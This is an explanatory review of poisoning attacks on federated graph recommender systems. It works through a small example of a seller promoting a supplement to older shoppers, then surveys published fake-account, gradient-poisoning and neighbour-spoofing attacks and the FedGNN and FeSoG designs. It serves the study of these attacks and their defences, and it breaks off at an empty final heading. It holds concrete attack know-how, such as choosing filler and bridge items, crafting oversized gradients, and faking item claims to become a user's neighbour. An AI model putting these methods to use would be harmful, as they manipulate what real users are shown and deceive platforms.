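# Poisoning federated graph recommender systems with false item ratings

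## How a federated graph recommender learns from ratings, and how a client can lie to it

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like items they have not tried, using earlier ratings from that person and others. Shops, video services and social networks use these predictions to decide what to show. Most recommender systems collect everybody's ratings on a central server, but a federated recommender leaves them on users' own phones and computers. Each device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its user's ratings and uploads only the resulting changes, which a server combines into one shared model. This protects users' privacy but also prevents the server from checking whether a rating is true.

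Suppose a seller of health supplements controls some users' shopping apps and wants the supplement to appear in older people's recommendations. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its motivating case and identifies older people by their purchases, such as medications and canes. The seller may have only the users' log-ins, and so enter five-star ratings for the supplement and leave the app to process them as usual. Or the seller may have rewritten the app to upload whatever the seller chooses. A graph with three users and three items is enough to show how much this difference matters.

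### Ratings as a graph

The ratings form a graph with users on one side and items on the other, and a line, called an edge, connects each user to every item they have rated. Ada has rated a cane and a blood-pressure monitor, Ben the monitor and the supplement, and Cara the supplement and the cane. The model represents each user and each item by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Real embeddings may hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The cane starts at (2, 0), the monitor at (2, 1) and the supplement at (0, 2). To predict a rating, the model takes the dot product of the user's and the item's embeddings, which means it multiplies the first numbers together, multiplies the second numbers together, and adds the results.

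A graph neural network (GNN) computes a node's embedding from those of its neighbours. He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, cut this operation down to a weighted sum, after finding that the extra machinery of earlier GNN recommenders made them harder to train and less accurate. In their rule a user's new embedding is the sum of the embeddings of the items that user rated, each divided by √(number of items the user rated) × √(number of users who rated the item). The division stops the numbers from growing with every step. In the example every user has two items and every item two users, so each divisor is √2 × √2 = 2 and the step amounts to a plain average. Ada's embedding becomes half of (2, 0) + (2, 1), which is (2, 0.5). The same step for all three users, with the items left at their starting values, gives these predictions:

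| User | Embedding after one step | Cane | Monitor | Supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (2, 0.5) | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Ben | (1, 1.5) | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Cara | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The full method also updates each item's embedding from the users who rated it, can repeat the step several times, and averages the results of all the steps. The first step updates Ada's embedding from the items she rated. The second adds the influence of other people who rated those items, so Cara, who also rated the cane, starts to affect Ada's embedding. This wider influence helps graphs improve recommendations, but it also gives an attacker a reason to add a false edge.

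The edge records only that a rating exists. The number of stars is used during training to measure the error in the model's predictions. FedGNN, an early federated graph recommender (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), measures it as the average squared difference between the predictions and the user's own ratings. Other systems ignore stars. *Guiding Federated Graph Recommendation with LLM-encoded knowledge* (2026) is one of several recent papers to use Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which trains the model to score items a user has interacted with above items the user has not. In these systems, a "rating" is a click or a purchase, and a false rating is an interaction that doesn't reflect real interest.

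### One round of federated training

*Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of a training round. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current shared parameters. Each client uses its own ratings to work out how the parameters should change to reduce its error, then uploads the result. The server averages what it receives into the parameters for the next round. Clients may send gradients, which give the direction and size of the change, or the changed parameters themselves.

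The average is often weighted. The standard rule, as given by Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*, weights each client in proportion to the number of ratings it holds. A client with 100 ratings then has ten times the weight of a client with 10, and a server that never sees the ratings has to trust the number each client reports.

The user's embedding normally stays on the device because it describes that person's tastes. The clients and the server share the table of item embeddings and any other weights, such as those of a neural network that turns two embeddings into a score. Each client also has only its own user's part of the graph, so Ada's phone holds Ada and the two items she rated, with no edge to Ben or Cara. Every item on this graph has one neighbour, Ada, which is why Qu and colleagues, who use LightGCN on the clients,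 run a single step of aggregation there. Recovering the missing links between users without exposing anyone's ratings is a separate research problem.

Now suppose the seller has Cara's login and has used it to give the supplement five stars, though Cara has never tried it. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all the other ratings match the model's predictions exactly, that each phone still takes plain averages, and that the three user embeddings stay fixed while the item's embedding changes. Real training would update the user embeddings too.

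Cara's phone predicts a rating of 2 for the supplement, but her rating is 5. With FedGNN's squared error averaged over her two ratings, the gradient for the supplement's embedding is the error times Cara's embedding: (2 − 5) × (1, 1) = (−3, −3). Ada has not rated the supplement and Ben's prediction already matches his rating, so their gradients for it are zero. Each of the three clients holds two ratings, so the server weights their gradients equally and gets an average of (−1, −1). Training subtracts a fraction of this average, set by the learning rate, from the embedding. At a learning rate of 0.1, the supplement's embedding moves from (0, 2) to (0.1, 2.1).

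Ada's predicted rating for the supplement rises from 1 to 1.25, and Ben's rises from 3 to 3.25, though the seller has no interest in Ben. In the next round, Ben's phone will send an update that moves the supplement's embedding back, because the prediction is now higher than his rating. Ada's phone won't, because she hasn't rated the supplement. Honest ratings of an item therefore counteract false ones. But only clients whose data include an item update its embedding (sparse aggregation), so an obscure product may have very few honest raters in a given round.

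### Where one false rating ends up

The five stars first change Cara's own embedding, from the cane's, (2, 0), to the average of the cane's and the supplement's, (1, 1). This embedding never leaves the phone and by itself affects only Cara's recommendations, but it sets the direction in which the supplement is pushed. The supplement moved by (0.1, 0.1), a multiple of (1, 1). An attacker who can only submit ratings can therefore also rate the items Ada rates, which gives the fake user an embedding like Ada's and pushes the supplement more directly towards her.

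The false rating changes the supplement's gradient, which the phone sends to the server. This changes the shared item table and therefore every user's predicted rating for the supplement. The graph also spreads the error to the cane. Cara's embedding is an average that includes the cane, so once the user embeddings are allowed to vary, part of the error on the supplement enters the cane's gradient. That gradient is (0, −3), although Cara rated the cane honestly. The server's averaged update moves the cane to (2, 0.1), nearer the supplement, and Ada's embedding, which includes the cane, shifts to (2, 0.55). That shift alone would raise her predicted rating for the supplement from 1 to 1.1. In a plain matrix-factorisation model, the error would not reach the cane in the same step, because each user's embedding is learned directly instead of being averaged from items.

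False ratings can also affect other users through shared weights. LightGCN has no weights beyond its embeddings, but in a system with a shared neural network, each client uploads gradients for that network computed from all its ratings, including false ones. The effect reaches all users and items, but it is diluted because every honest client in the round trains the same weights, whereas only a handful may be training the supplement's embedding.

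In some systems, a false rating can directly change another client's graph. To restore the missing links between users, Wu and colleagues have each client encrypt the identities of its rated items and send them, with its user embedding, to a separate matching server. That server finds users who have rated the same items and sends each of them the others' anonymous embeddings to add to their local graphs, regardless of how many stars they gave. If Cara rates a cane, her embedding can be added to the graphs of other people who rated it, so an attacker who can only falsify ratings can still partly choose whose graphs to enter. Qu and colleagues instead restore links by letting willing users share some ratings with the server, which builds a graph from them. A false rating shared this way becomes an edge in the server's graph, where the server can inspect it.

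An ordinary federated server can still recover some information about a client's ratings. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* that a curious server can identify which items a client has rated by their nonzero gradients, and can infer the ratings from uploads in two consecutive rounds. Designers treat this as a privacy leak and add noise or decoy items to prevent it. But even if a server recovered Cara's five-star rating exactly, that would show only that her phone held the rating, not whether anyone had liked the supplement.

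### False ratings and false updates

So far the app has worked correctly on bad data, which limits the damage. If the predicted rating for the supplement is 2 and the scale ends at 5, the error cannot exceed 3, and it shrinks as the prediction approaches 5. To have a larger effect, the seller needs more accounts or better-chosen ratings.

A seller who has rewritten the app is not bound by this limit. Cara's client could upload (−72, 48) as its gradient for the supplement, which no rating on the scale would produce. With the user embeddings again held fixed, the server's average moves the supplement's embedding to (2.4, 0.4). Ada's predicted rating jumps from 1 to 5 in a single round, while Ben's stays at exactly 3, so his phone computes no correction. A server that uses robust aggregation, a rule that drops or downweights suspicious updates, might discard an upload this large. But the seller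 could spread the same change over many clients and rounds.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack that inserts or modifies training samples, which for a recommender means entering false ratings. In model poisoning, also called "gradient poisoning", the attacker controls the model or its parameters, in a federated system by sending malicious updates. Data poisoning works against any system that learns from data, but model poisoning requires a way to reach the parameters directly, which every client in a federated system has.

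Either method can be used for a targeted or an untargeted attack. A targeted attack changes chosen recommendations, usually by pushing an item up or down. It can affect everyone, a group such as older shoppers, or one person. *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that controls the predicted ratings of ten items for a single user. An untargeted attack makes the model worse for everybody, which might suit a rival company. NIST calls this an availability attack and notes that in federated learning it usually requires control of a large percentage of the clients.

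Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little or none, and gray-box for anything in between. *IndirectAD* (2025), a data-poisoning method, assumes a black-box attacker who opens new accounts, does not know which model the service runs, and has only part of the training data, which they use to train a substitute model to practise on. Someone who has opened up a federated app knows more from the start, because the server sends the current item table to the phone. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who sees the shared parameters in each round and can read and alter everything on the malicious clients, but sees no honest user's ratings or embedding.

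To compute (−72, 48), the seller had to know Ada's and Ben's embeddings, which are private. Published attacks get around this, though some need more information than others. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (2024) criticizes one earlier method, FedRecAttack, for requiring knowledge of genuine users' ratings, and Sun and colleagues point out that another, PipAttack, assumes the attacker knows which items are popular. A third method uses no information about real users and draws random embeddings to stand in for theirs.

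Papers report the attacker's share of clients as a percentage, and even a small percentage can mean many clients. Yan and colleagues report strong results with 0.1% of users malicious, which in a service with a million clients would be a thousand phones running altered software. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, consider the often-assumed 1% a considerable expense for a real attacker.

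Many of the published attacks on federated recommenders are model poisoning, including three of the four that Sun and colleagues list in their table. In this literature, "malicious ratings" can mean that the attacker entered false ratings or that they changed the software, and the label on the attack doesn't always make clear which. The fourth attack in the table, FedAttack, trains malicious clients on deliberately reversed examples, using items the user would probably like as dislikes and the least suitable items as likes. Sun and colleagues classify it as data poisoning because only the training examples change, while Wang and colleagues discuss it among the model-poisoning attacks because the clients upload poisoned gradients. Wang and colleagues' classification seems closer to what an attacker would have to do, since someone with only a log-in can give five stars to an unsuitable item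 but normally can't choose which unrated items the training program treats as dislikes.

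## Attackers who can only enter false ratings

The weakest attacker in the supplement example has some accounts and can only rate items through the ordinary app. Researchers have mostly studied this attacker on recommenders that keep all ratings on a central server, so the clearest measurements come from those systems.

### Choosing what a fake account rates

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a central recommender that uses a graph but no neural network. It ranks items for each user with a random walk. The walk starts at the user's node and moves back and forth between users and items, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its star rating. At every step, the walk has a fixed chance of jumping back to the starting node, set to 30% in most of the experiments. The system recommends the items the walk visits most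 often among those the user hasn't rated.

In the three-shopper graph, with every rating at five stars, 5.7% of the steps in Ada's walk land on the supplement. A fake account that gives the supplement five stars and rates nothing else raises this to 6.3%. If the account also gives the cane five stars, the share rises to 6.6%, because the walk can now go from Ada's cane to the fake account and then to the supplement. The extra items that a fake account rates are called filler items, and the attacker's main problem is choosing them well.

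Fang and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. The attacker can add a limited number of fake users, each of whom rates the target item and up to ten fillers. The aim is to maximise the target's hit ratio, the share of real users who find it in their top ten. An exact solution is computationally out of reach, so they approximate it:

1. Add the fake users one at a time, each to a graph that already contains the earlier ones.
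2. Replace the hit ratio with a smoother quantity. For each item *i* in a real user's recommendation list, compute *g*(*p*ᵢ − *p*ₜ), where *p*ᵢ and *p*ₜ are the shares of that user's walk on item *i* and on the target, and *g*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*/0.01)). The result is close to 1 while item *i* is well ahead of the target and close to 0 once the target is well ahead. The sum over the list is roughly the number of items the target still has to overtake.
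3. Let the fake user's ratings take any value from 0 to 5, and use gradient descent to reduce this sum over all real users who haven't rated the target, with a penalty on large ratings.
4. Keep the ten items with the largest values as fillers, but discard the values. Draw each filler's stars from a normal distribution fitted to real users' ratings of that item, so that the account resembles ordinary users, and give the target five stars.

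The second and third steps use every real user's walk, so the attacker needs the complete table of who rated what. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker can collect this table because it is usually public. In their main experiments, the attacker also knows the algorithm and the 30% setting.

They tested the attack on 943 MovieLens users and 5,073 users of Amazon's video service. The target items here had at most five real ratings, and the figures are the average share of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target.

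| | MovieLens, 1% fake users | MovieLens, 5% | Amazon video, 1% | Amazon video, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Random fillers | 0 | 0 | 3.17% | 25.00% |
| Optimised fillers | 0.42% | 1.31% | 5.76% | 28.45% |

The paper's best-known result is that 1% fake users can make an item reach about 580 times more people. This comes from the video data, where the item's reach rose from 0.01% to 5.76% of users, or from an average of about half a user to roughly 290. The multiple is so large mainly because the starting point was almost zero, and random fillers already achieved a multiple of more than 300. The video data are also very sparse, with fewer than ten ratings per user and fewer than five per item, so about 50 fake five-star ratings easily outnumber an item's genuine ones. MovieLens has over 100 ratings per user, and there the optimised attack reached about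 four people.

Optimisation also stopped helping when the attacker was wrong about which algorithm the recommender used. Fang and colleagues used the same fake users against a matrix-factorisation recommender, this time with randomly chosen target items. On the video data, 1% fake users put the target item in the top ten for 41% to 42% of users, whichever method picked the filler items.

### Fewer ratings, better placed

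Wang, Liu and Shen (2023), in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering*, studied the same problem in LightGCN, but without fake accounts. Their attacker persuades a few existing users to rate the target, for instance by sending them vouchers. A seller with Cara's log-in is in much the same position. The attacker must then choose which users to target.

The attacker in this study sees the whole graph and the trained model. They compute how much each possible new edge would raise the target's predicted ratings relative to those of the items currently recommended. Including the many users who are far from being recommended the target makes this calculation noisy, so the method drops everyone whose predicted score for the target, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is below 0.95. It then adds the few edges that would do most to get the target recommended to the remaining users.

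Wang, Liu and Shen tested this on Gowalla, a record of the places that 29,858 people checked in to. Adding seven chosen ratings put an obscure place into the top 50 of 41 other users on average, and adding twelve put it there for 118. The same numbers of ratings from randomly chosen users put it there for less than one user on average. But these results come from adding edges to the graph of an already trained model. When they retrained the model from scratch, the seven chosen ratings put the place into the top 50 of 23 users, and seven random ones put it there for 9. On Yelp, 17 chosen ratings put a place into the top 50 of 61 users before retraining and 23 after.

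Services retrain their models to keep up with new ratings, so the lower figures better indicate the lasting effect. Three extra people per false rating is a good result for a seller. But 23 people are less than 0.1% of Gowalla's users, and an item in someone's top 50 may never appear on their screen.

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger effects from a single fake user. A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. Here the trigger is one fake user linked to 20 target items, and the attack tries to get those items recommended to a chosen class of users. On four datasets, at least 99% of the targeted users had target items in their top ten, and these items filled 71% to 92% of those places. A simple attack with random fake users equal to 20% of the user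 base reached only 19% to 27% of the targeted users.

The attack made other recommendations somewhat less accurate. Li and colleagues report a loss within about 5%, which is correct in percentage points. But on Amazon books, the hit rate for items people wanted fell from 20.1% to 17.1%, a relative loss of 15%.

Someone with only a log-in probably could not carry out this attack. The method averages the embeddings of the 20 items and uses a small neural network to turn the result into the fake user's embedding. Ordinary ratings give an attacker much less control. In the example, Cara's embedding could only be an average of the items she had rated. The method also trains this network together with the recommender and adds terms to the recommender's training loss that favour the target items. Li and colleagues describe the recommender's own training procedure as unchanged, but their combined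 loss requires influence over training that entering ratings doesn't provide. The 99% is better read as a result for an attacker with access to the training process.

### Fake-rating attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to reduce how many fake accounts the attacker needs and how much the attacker has to know. *IndirectAD* reduces the number of accounts by using a trigger item, an ordinary product that is easier to promote than the target. For example, a seller who wants to reach older shoppers could use a cane as the trigger. The fake accounts rate both products so the model learns to associate them, and the attacker then adjusts the accounts' other ratings to promote the pair. To find a good trigger, the attacker tries one step of promotion for each candidate on a substitute model and keeps the item on which that step has the largest effect.

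On Amazon books, ten fake accounts (0.1% of the users in the attacker's data) raised the target's top-20 hit rate from zero to 1.14% in a group of people with similar tastes. Five accounts raised it to 0.38%. The closest earlier attack left it at zero with either five or ten accounts. All the hit rates reported for this group are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the group had about 1,050 members and that 1.14% was 12 people. When the target group was a random third of all users, ten accounts produced a hit rate of 0.40%. These effects are real for so few accounts, but small. None of the three recommenders tested was graph-based, and the paper warns against treating the results as evidence about large commercial platforms.

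*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these results for graph-based recommenders. Its system, AGAS, uses a language model to coordinate a group of fake accounts over 18 rounds. Some accounts test how the recommender responds, some rate ordinary items as cover, some promote the target item, and some stay inactive. The model tracks the target's position in the recommendation lists shown to the fake accounts, and slows down or replaces accounts when the platform seems to be filtering them.

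Against LightGCN and similar models, AGAS relies on bridge items, Nguyen and colleagues' term for products that many of the target's real raters have also rated. A fake account that rates both a bridge item and the target gives the graph a short path from the target to new users. The cane plays the same role in Ada's random walk. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the bridge-item step, it weakened the attack more against LightGCN than against NeuMF, a neural recommender with no graph.

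AGAS beat every earlier attack in the comparison at promoting unpopular items, on both graph-based and other recommenders. On a matrix-factorisation model trained on the smaller MovieLens dataset, it put the target item in the top-ten recommendations of 4.0% of users, compared with 1.4% for the next best attack and 0.2% without an attack. Five existing detectors caught between 26% and 35% of its fake accounts. The full attack took about 24 minutes to run. It still needed a fair number of accounts, since the tests of different budgets used fake users equal to 0.5% to 3% of the user base.

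Nguyen and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker can't see the model, but the attacker still needs real users' ratings. AGAS takes the clean rating matrix as an input, and finding bridge items requires knowing what else the target's real raters have rated.

### What the attacker loses when ratings stay on devices

All of these attacks use other people's ratings to decide what the fake accounts should rate. In a federated recommender, those ratings are on other people's phones. Rong, He and Chen (2022), in *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios*, conclude that data poisoning is therefore a weak threat to such systems. An attacker can enter only a limited number of false ratings, so each one has to be well chosen, and the methods for choosing them need data that the attacker doesn't have. The attacker can still use the crude version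 with random fillers, but Rong, He and Chen expect it to have little effect.

They tested that version on a federated recommender based on neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which feeds a user's and an item's embeddings into a small neural network and uses no graph. The fake users rated randomly selected items and the target, the least popular item in the data. These fake users made up 0.5% of users on MovieLens (about 30 accounts) and 0.1% on Amazon digital music (about 17). Rong and colleagues measured the exposure ratio (ER@K), the share of users who have not interacted with the target item and find it in their top K recommendations. The false ratings had no effect on the exposure ratio, even in the top 30. When the same number of clients uploaded altered gradients, it rose close to 100%.

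Among these studies, this is the closest to a direct test. The result fits the argument, but it can't show that federation made the difference, because Rong and colleagues ran no central version for comparison. They attribute the failure to the small number of fake users. Random fillers also did nothing to promote unpopular MovieLens items in the central system that Fang and colleagues attacked, even when fake users were ten times as common. The random attack worked well on the sparse video data, but the smallest share of fake users that Fang and colleagues tried there was 0.5%, five times the share that Rong and colleagues used on digital music.

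There is also reason to expect that a false rating, once chosen, does as much harm in a federated system as in a central one. The server in this experiment adds up the clients' gradients and moves the shared parameters by a multiple of the sum. Since the gradient of a total loss is the sum of the gradients of its parts, a central server holding those users' ratings would take the same step. Unless the server trims updates or adds noise to them, Cara's false five stars count for as much as they would in a central system. For a model like NCF, then, federation makes effective false ratings harder to choose but doesn't reduce their effect once chosen.

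A GNN differs because a false rating changes the graph itself. On a central server, a new edge to the supplement immediately changes the supplement's embedding and therefore everyone's predictions, which is how Wang, Liu and Shen got their higher figures without retraining. If each phone holds only its own user's edges, the new rating can affect other people's predictions only through training, so the figures after retraining are the closer comparison. Bridge items should also be somewhat less effective, since no phone's graph contains the path from a real user through the bridge and the fake account to the target.

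The attacker still has some information to work with. Shops often publish reviews, which show some of what people rated, although fake accounts designed on data from an unrelated platform may work less well, according to *IndirectAD*. An attacker can also see the recommendations shown to their own accounts, which AGAS uses as feedback to adjust its campaign. And the seller in the example can guess without a rating matrix that people who buy canes also buy blood-pressure monitors.

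Federation also limits the defender, because the server never sees the ratings and so can't run a classifier like the one Fang and colleagues trained to spot fake accounts. That classifier used features of an account's ratings, such as how far they lay from each item's average. With 1% fake users on the video data, it missed 22% of the fake users and wrongly flagged about 7% of real ones. Removing the flagged accounts still cut the hit ratio for a randomly chosen target from 6.25% to 1.97%.

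### Damage without anyone else's ratings

*FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker who can read the shared model can choose harmful training data without seeing any other user's ratings. The attack is meant to make a federated recommender worse for everyone. To reverse likes and dislikes, each malicious client compares its own user's embedding with those of all the items it knows about, then treats the closest items as dislikes and the most distant as likes. It trains normally on these examples and uploads the resulting gradient unaltered.

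The effect of this choice is easy to calculate for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, the training method FedAttack uses as its example. The size of each correction is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*d*), where *d* is the liked item's score minus the disliked item's. Suppose the model scores an honest client's liked item at 4.5 and disliked item at 1. Then *d* is 3.5 and the factor is 0.03, because the model already ranks the two correctly. If a malicious client swaps the labels, *d* becomes −3.5 and the factor is 0.97, about 33 times as large. The factor can never exceed 1, so the attacker stays within the limits of ordinary training.

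The researchers tested FedAttack on NCF and on BERT4Rec, which predicts a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. Neither is a GNN. With 1% of clients malicious, the share of people whose next item appeared in their top five recommendations fell by 7% to 14% of its original value, depending on the model and dataset. With 5% malicious, it fell by 17% to 23%. For example, 5% malicious clients reduced the share for NCF on MovieLens from 1.35% to 1.09%.

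False ratings were much less effective when attackers chose them without using the model. One comparison attack swapped the labels on each malicious client's existing examples, so liked items became disliked and vice versa. With 1% of clients malicious, this slightly improved NCF's accuracy on both datasets, and with 5% it reduced accuracy by only about 3% to 6% across the two models. Recommenders already learn from noisy behaviour, so a few more wrong labels make little difference unless an attacker chooses them for their effect.

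Wu and colleagues also tried filtering the updates to stop FedAttack. They tested five forms of robust aggregation on MovieLens with 5% malicious clients, and none fully protected the model. Three of them, including taking the median of the updates, reduced accuracy by more than some of the attacks did. Malicious clients resembled real people with varied tastes, because many honest clients also sent unusual gradients.

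These results show that the item embeddings the server sends to every client were enough to choose damaging examples. This counts against the argument that data poisoning must be weak in federated systems because the attacker can't see the rating matrix. But someone with only a log-in can't read those embeddings or relabel the training examples. At most, they could guess which products are unsuitable and rate them highly, and the weak results of label swapping suggest this wouldn't achieve much.

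None of these studies tests targeted, ratings-only poisoning of a federated GNN. The attacks on graph-based recommenders were all against centralized systems. Rong and colleagues used fake users to target an item in a federated system, but that system had no graph, and FedAttack is untargeted and relies on relabelled examples. The centralized results are a poor basis for estimating what a seller with a few accounts could achieve against a federated GNN. The seller's success probably depends on how the system restores the missing links between users, because matching like FedGNN's would give a false rating a more direct route to other users than the shared item table does.

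## Two federated graph recommenders and what they trust their clients to do

FedGNN and FeSoG, both from 2021, restore some of the links that a federated graph recommender loses when each phone holds only its own user's ratings. FedGNN finds people who have rated the same items. FeSoG is designed for services where users name friends or reviewers they trust, and uses those links. Both are meant to keep the server from learning what people rated, and both leave most of the computation to client software that the server can't inspect.

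### FedGNN's training and its disguises

Wu and colleagues mainly use a graph attention network on each phone's local graph. This is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Each embedding has 256 numbers, and the phone computes gradients for the embeddings and the network's weights.

To hide which items the user has rated, the phone also picks 1,000 pseudo-items, which the user has never rated, and gives them random gradients. It draws these from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the gradients of the real items. Then it applies local differential privacy (LDP) to everything it is about to send:

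*g̃* = clip(*g*, δ) + Laplace(0, λ)

The clipping step limits the gradient *g* to a maximum size δ, set to 0.1, and the second term adds random noise of scale λ, set to 0.2. Wu and colleagues measure the protection by a privacy budget ε, which is at most 2δ/λ, or 1 with these settings. A smaller budget means an observer can learn less from the upload. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.28, nearly three times the largest value clipping allows, so the server must average uploads from many clients (128 per round in the experiments) to recover a useful signal.

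The budget of 1 gives weaker protection than it sounds, because clipping in this version limits the largest number in the gradient. The bound therefore applies to each uploaded number separately, and an upload contains many thousands. The journal version, *A federated graph neural network framework for privacy-preserving personalization* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), instead describes a limit on the sum of the numbers' absolute values. It also multiplies the budget by the number of passes through the data, which gives 3.

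These steps would hinder a seller who has only Cara's log-in. Her false five-star rating of the supplement produced a gradient of (−3, −3), which clipping reduces to (−0.1, −0.1). An honest rating that differed from the prediction by a tenth of a star would produce a gradient of the same size.

The pseudo-items would probably weaken the false rating further. If the user embeddings stay fixed, Cara's gradient for the cane is zero, so the mean of her two gradients is (−1.5, −1.5). Her phone then draws gradients for 1,000 other items from a distribution centred on that mean. Before clipping, those items get on average half the push intended for the supplement. This is an untested inference from the formula, and the effect would be smaller for an account with many honest ratings.

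A seller who has rewritten the app can skip all of this. The phone clips the gradients, and the published algorithm does not have the server clip them again. Honest clients also upload noisy gradients for a thousand items their users never rated, so a gradient for an unrated supplement would not look suspicious by itself.

### How FedGNN finds neighbours

After two of the three passes through the data, FedGNN expands the local graphs by using the matching server to exchange embeddings between users with an item in common. The recommendation server first sends every client the same key for encrypting its item IDs. The matching server, run by a third party, can't decrypt the IDs but can detect when two match.

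In the 2021 version this happens once, and the neighbours' embeddings then stay fixed. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, FedGNN's root mean squared error was 0.920 stars, compared with 0.905 for the best central system in the comparison and 0.948 for a federated matrix-factorisation system. Versions of FedGNN without the extra neighbours were less accurate.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues wrote that the third-party server need not be trusted. In the 2022 journal version, which renames the system FedPerGNN, they called that server trusted and described the assumption that it won't collude with the recommendation server as "somewhat strong". They also acknowledged that a large number of malicious clients might defeat the system.

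Even separating the two servers may protect users less than the papers suggest. Matching works only if every phone encrypts the same item ID to the same text, and every phone has the key for doing this. A third-party server that obtained the key from one phone could encrypt the whole catalogue and compare the results with what users had sent, without the private key or the recommendation server's help. This attack is an inference from the protocol. Wu and colleagues discuss only the case where the two servers share the private key.

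### Becoming someone's neighbour

Neither server checks whether a user has rated the items their client claims. A seller with only an ordinary account has to rate a cane to become a neighbour of people who bought one. With a modified app, the seller can claim the cane without rating it, or claim every item in the catalogue, and can send any user embedding.

The example graph shows how much this could change a prediction. Suppose the phones still take plain averages, and Ada's phone adds Cara, who also rated the cane, as a neighbour alongside Ada's two items. (Leaving out Ben keeps the sum short.) Before the false rating, Cara's embedding is (2, 0), and Ada's predicted rating for the supplement is 0.67. The false rating changes Cara's embedding to (1, 1), which raises Ada's prediction to 1.33, even though the supplement's embedding hasn't changed. If a rewritten app sends (2, 6.5) as Cara's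 embedding, Ada's prediction rises to 5.

Training on Ada's phone would partly counteract this. Her predicted rating for the blood-pressure monitor would also jump, to 6.5, and since she has rated the monitor, her phone would train to reduce that error. A real cane might have hundreds of buyers, and then one false neighbour would have little influence unless the attention network gave it a high weight. The method looks more promising for reaching the few people who share an obscure item.

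The journal version may give a false neighbour slightly more influence. In the 2021 version, the phone connected neighbours only to its own user's node, a design Wu and colleagues chose to protect privacy against malicious participants. The journal version connects each neighbour to the items that neighbour shares with the user, so a false claim about a cane would also affect how Ada's phone represents the cane. It also runs three rounds of expansion and periodically updates the neighbours' embeddings.

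A false claim also gives the attacker information, because a client that claims to have rated a cane receives the embeddings of people who really did. The embeddings are anonymous, but the seller of the supplement wants to reach older shoppers as a group and doesn't need their names. A rewritten app could use those embeddings to calculate which change to the supplement's embedding would raise its predicted ratings among those shoppers.

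Nobody appears to have tested either use of a false claim. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) attacked FedGNN through uploaded gradients instead.

Later designs find neighbours differently, but they still depend on what clients send. *Cluster-Enhanced Federated Graph Neural Network for Recommendation* (2024) removes the third-party server because of its cost and the risk of collusion. The main server holds all the user embeddings and groups users whose embeddings are similar. Each user's neighbours are the other members of their group. A client that could choose its own embedding could presumably choose its group. *Garland* (2026) adds integrity checks, but these are meant to catch dishonest servers.

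### FeSoG, step by step

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Social Recommendation with Graph Neural Network*, avoid the matching problem by using links that users have already made. Each phone stores its user's ratings and list of friends. A training round works as follows:

1. **Download.** The server picks a batch of clients, for instance 128, and sends them the network's weights and the complete tables of user and item embeddings. Each client looks up its own user, that user's friends and the items they have rated.

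2. **Attention.** For each friend, a small network compares the friend's embedding with the user's and produces a score. The client converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to combine the friends' embeddings into a summary *f*. It does the same for the rated items, using a separate network, to get a summary *s*. The user's new embedding is *u′* = γ₁*u* + γ₂*f* + γ₃*s*, where *u* is the embedding from the server's table and the three γ weights, also computed by attention, add up to 1.

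3. **Prediction.** The predicted rating for item *t* is the dot product *R̂*ₜ = *u′* · *v*ₜ, where *v*ₜ is the item's embedding.

4. **Pseudo-items.** The client picks some items the user hasn't rated, predicts their ratings and rounds each prediction to a whole number. It then treats the rounded number as the user's rating.

5. **Loss.** The client measures its error as *L* = √(Σ(*R*ₜ − *R̂*ₜ)² / *n*). The sum covers both rated items and pseudo-items, but in the published formula *n* counts only the rated ones.

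6. **LDP.** The client computes the gradient *g* of this loss and uploads *g̃* = clip(*g*, δ) + Laplace(0, λ × mean(*g*)), with δ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1. The noise grows and shrinks with the gradient because Liu and colleagues consider a fixed amount unsuitable for gradients of very different sizes.

7. **Aggregation.** Each client *k* also reports *N*ₖ, the number of its rated items plus its pseudo-items. The server updates the parameters with the weighted average *ḡ* = Σ*N*ₖ*g̃*ₖ / Σ*N*ₖ.

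The weighted average in the last step is the published formula for the network's weights. The formula for an item's embedding has the same numerator but divides by the number of interactions involving that item. Taken literally, this isn't an average, and a client could increase its effect on an item by reporting a higher *N*ₖ. Liu and colleagues call all the results weighted averages, so the difference may be a notation error.

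In tests on two sets of shopping reviews, Ciao and Epinions, and on film ratings from Filmtrust, FeSoG was more accurate than FedGNN, but neither did well. On Ciao, where ratings run from 1 to 5, FeSoG's root mean squared error was 1.91 and FedGNN's was 2.02, while the best centralized system's was 0.97. Guessing 3 for every item would give an error of at most 2. FeSoG is a useful target for studying attacks, but a shop would have little reason to run a model this inaccurate on such data.

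### What FeSoG's server takes on trust

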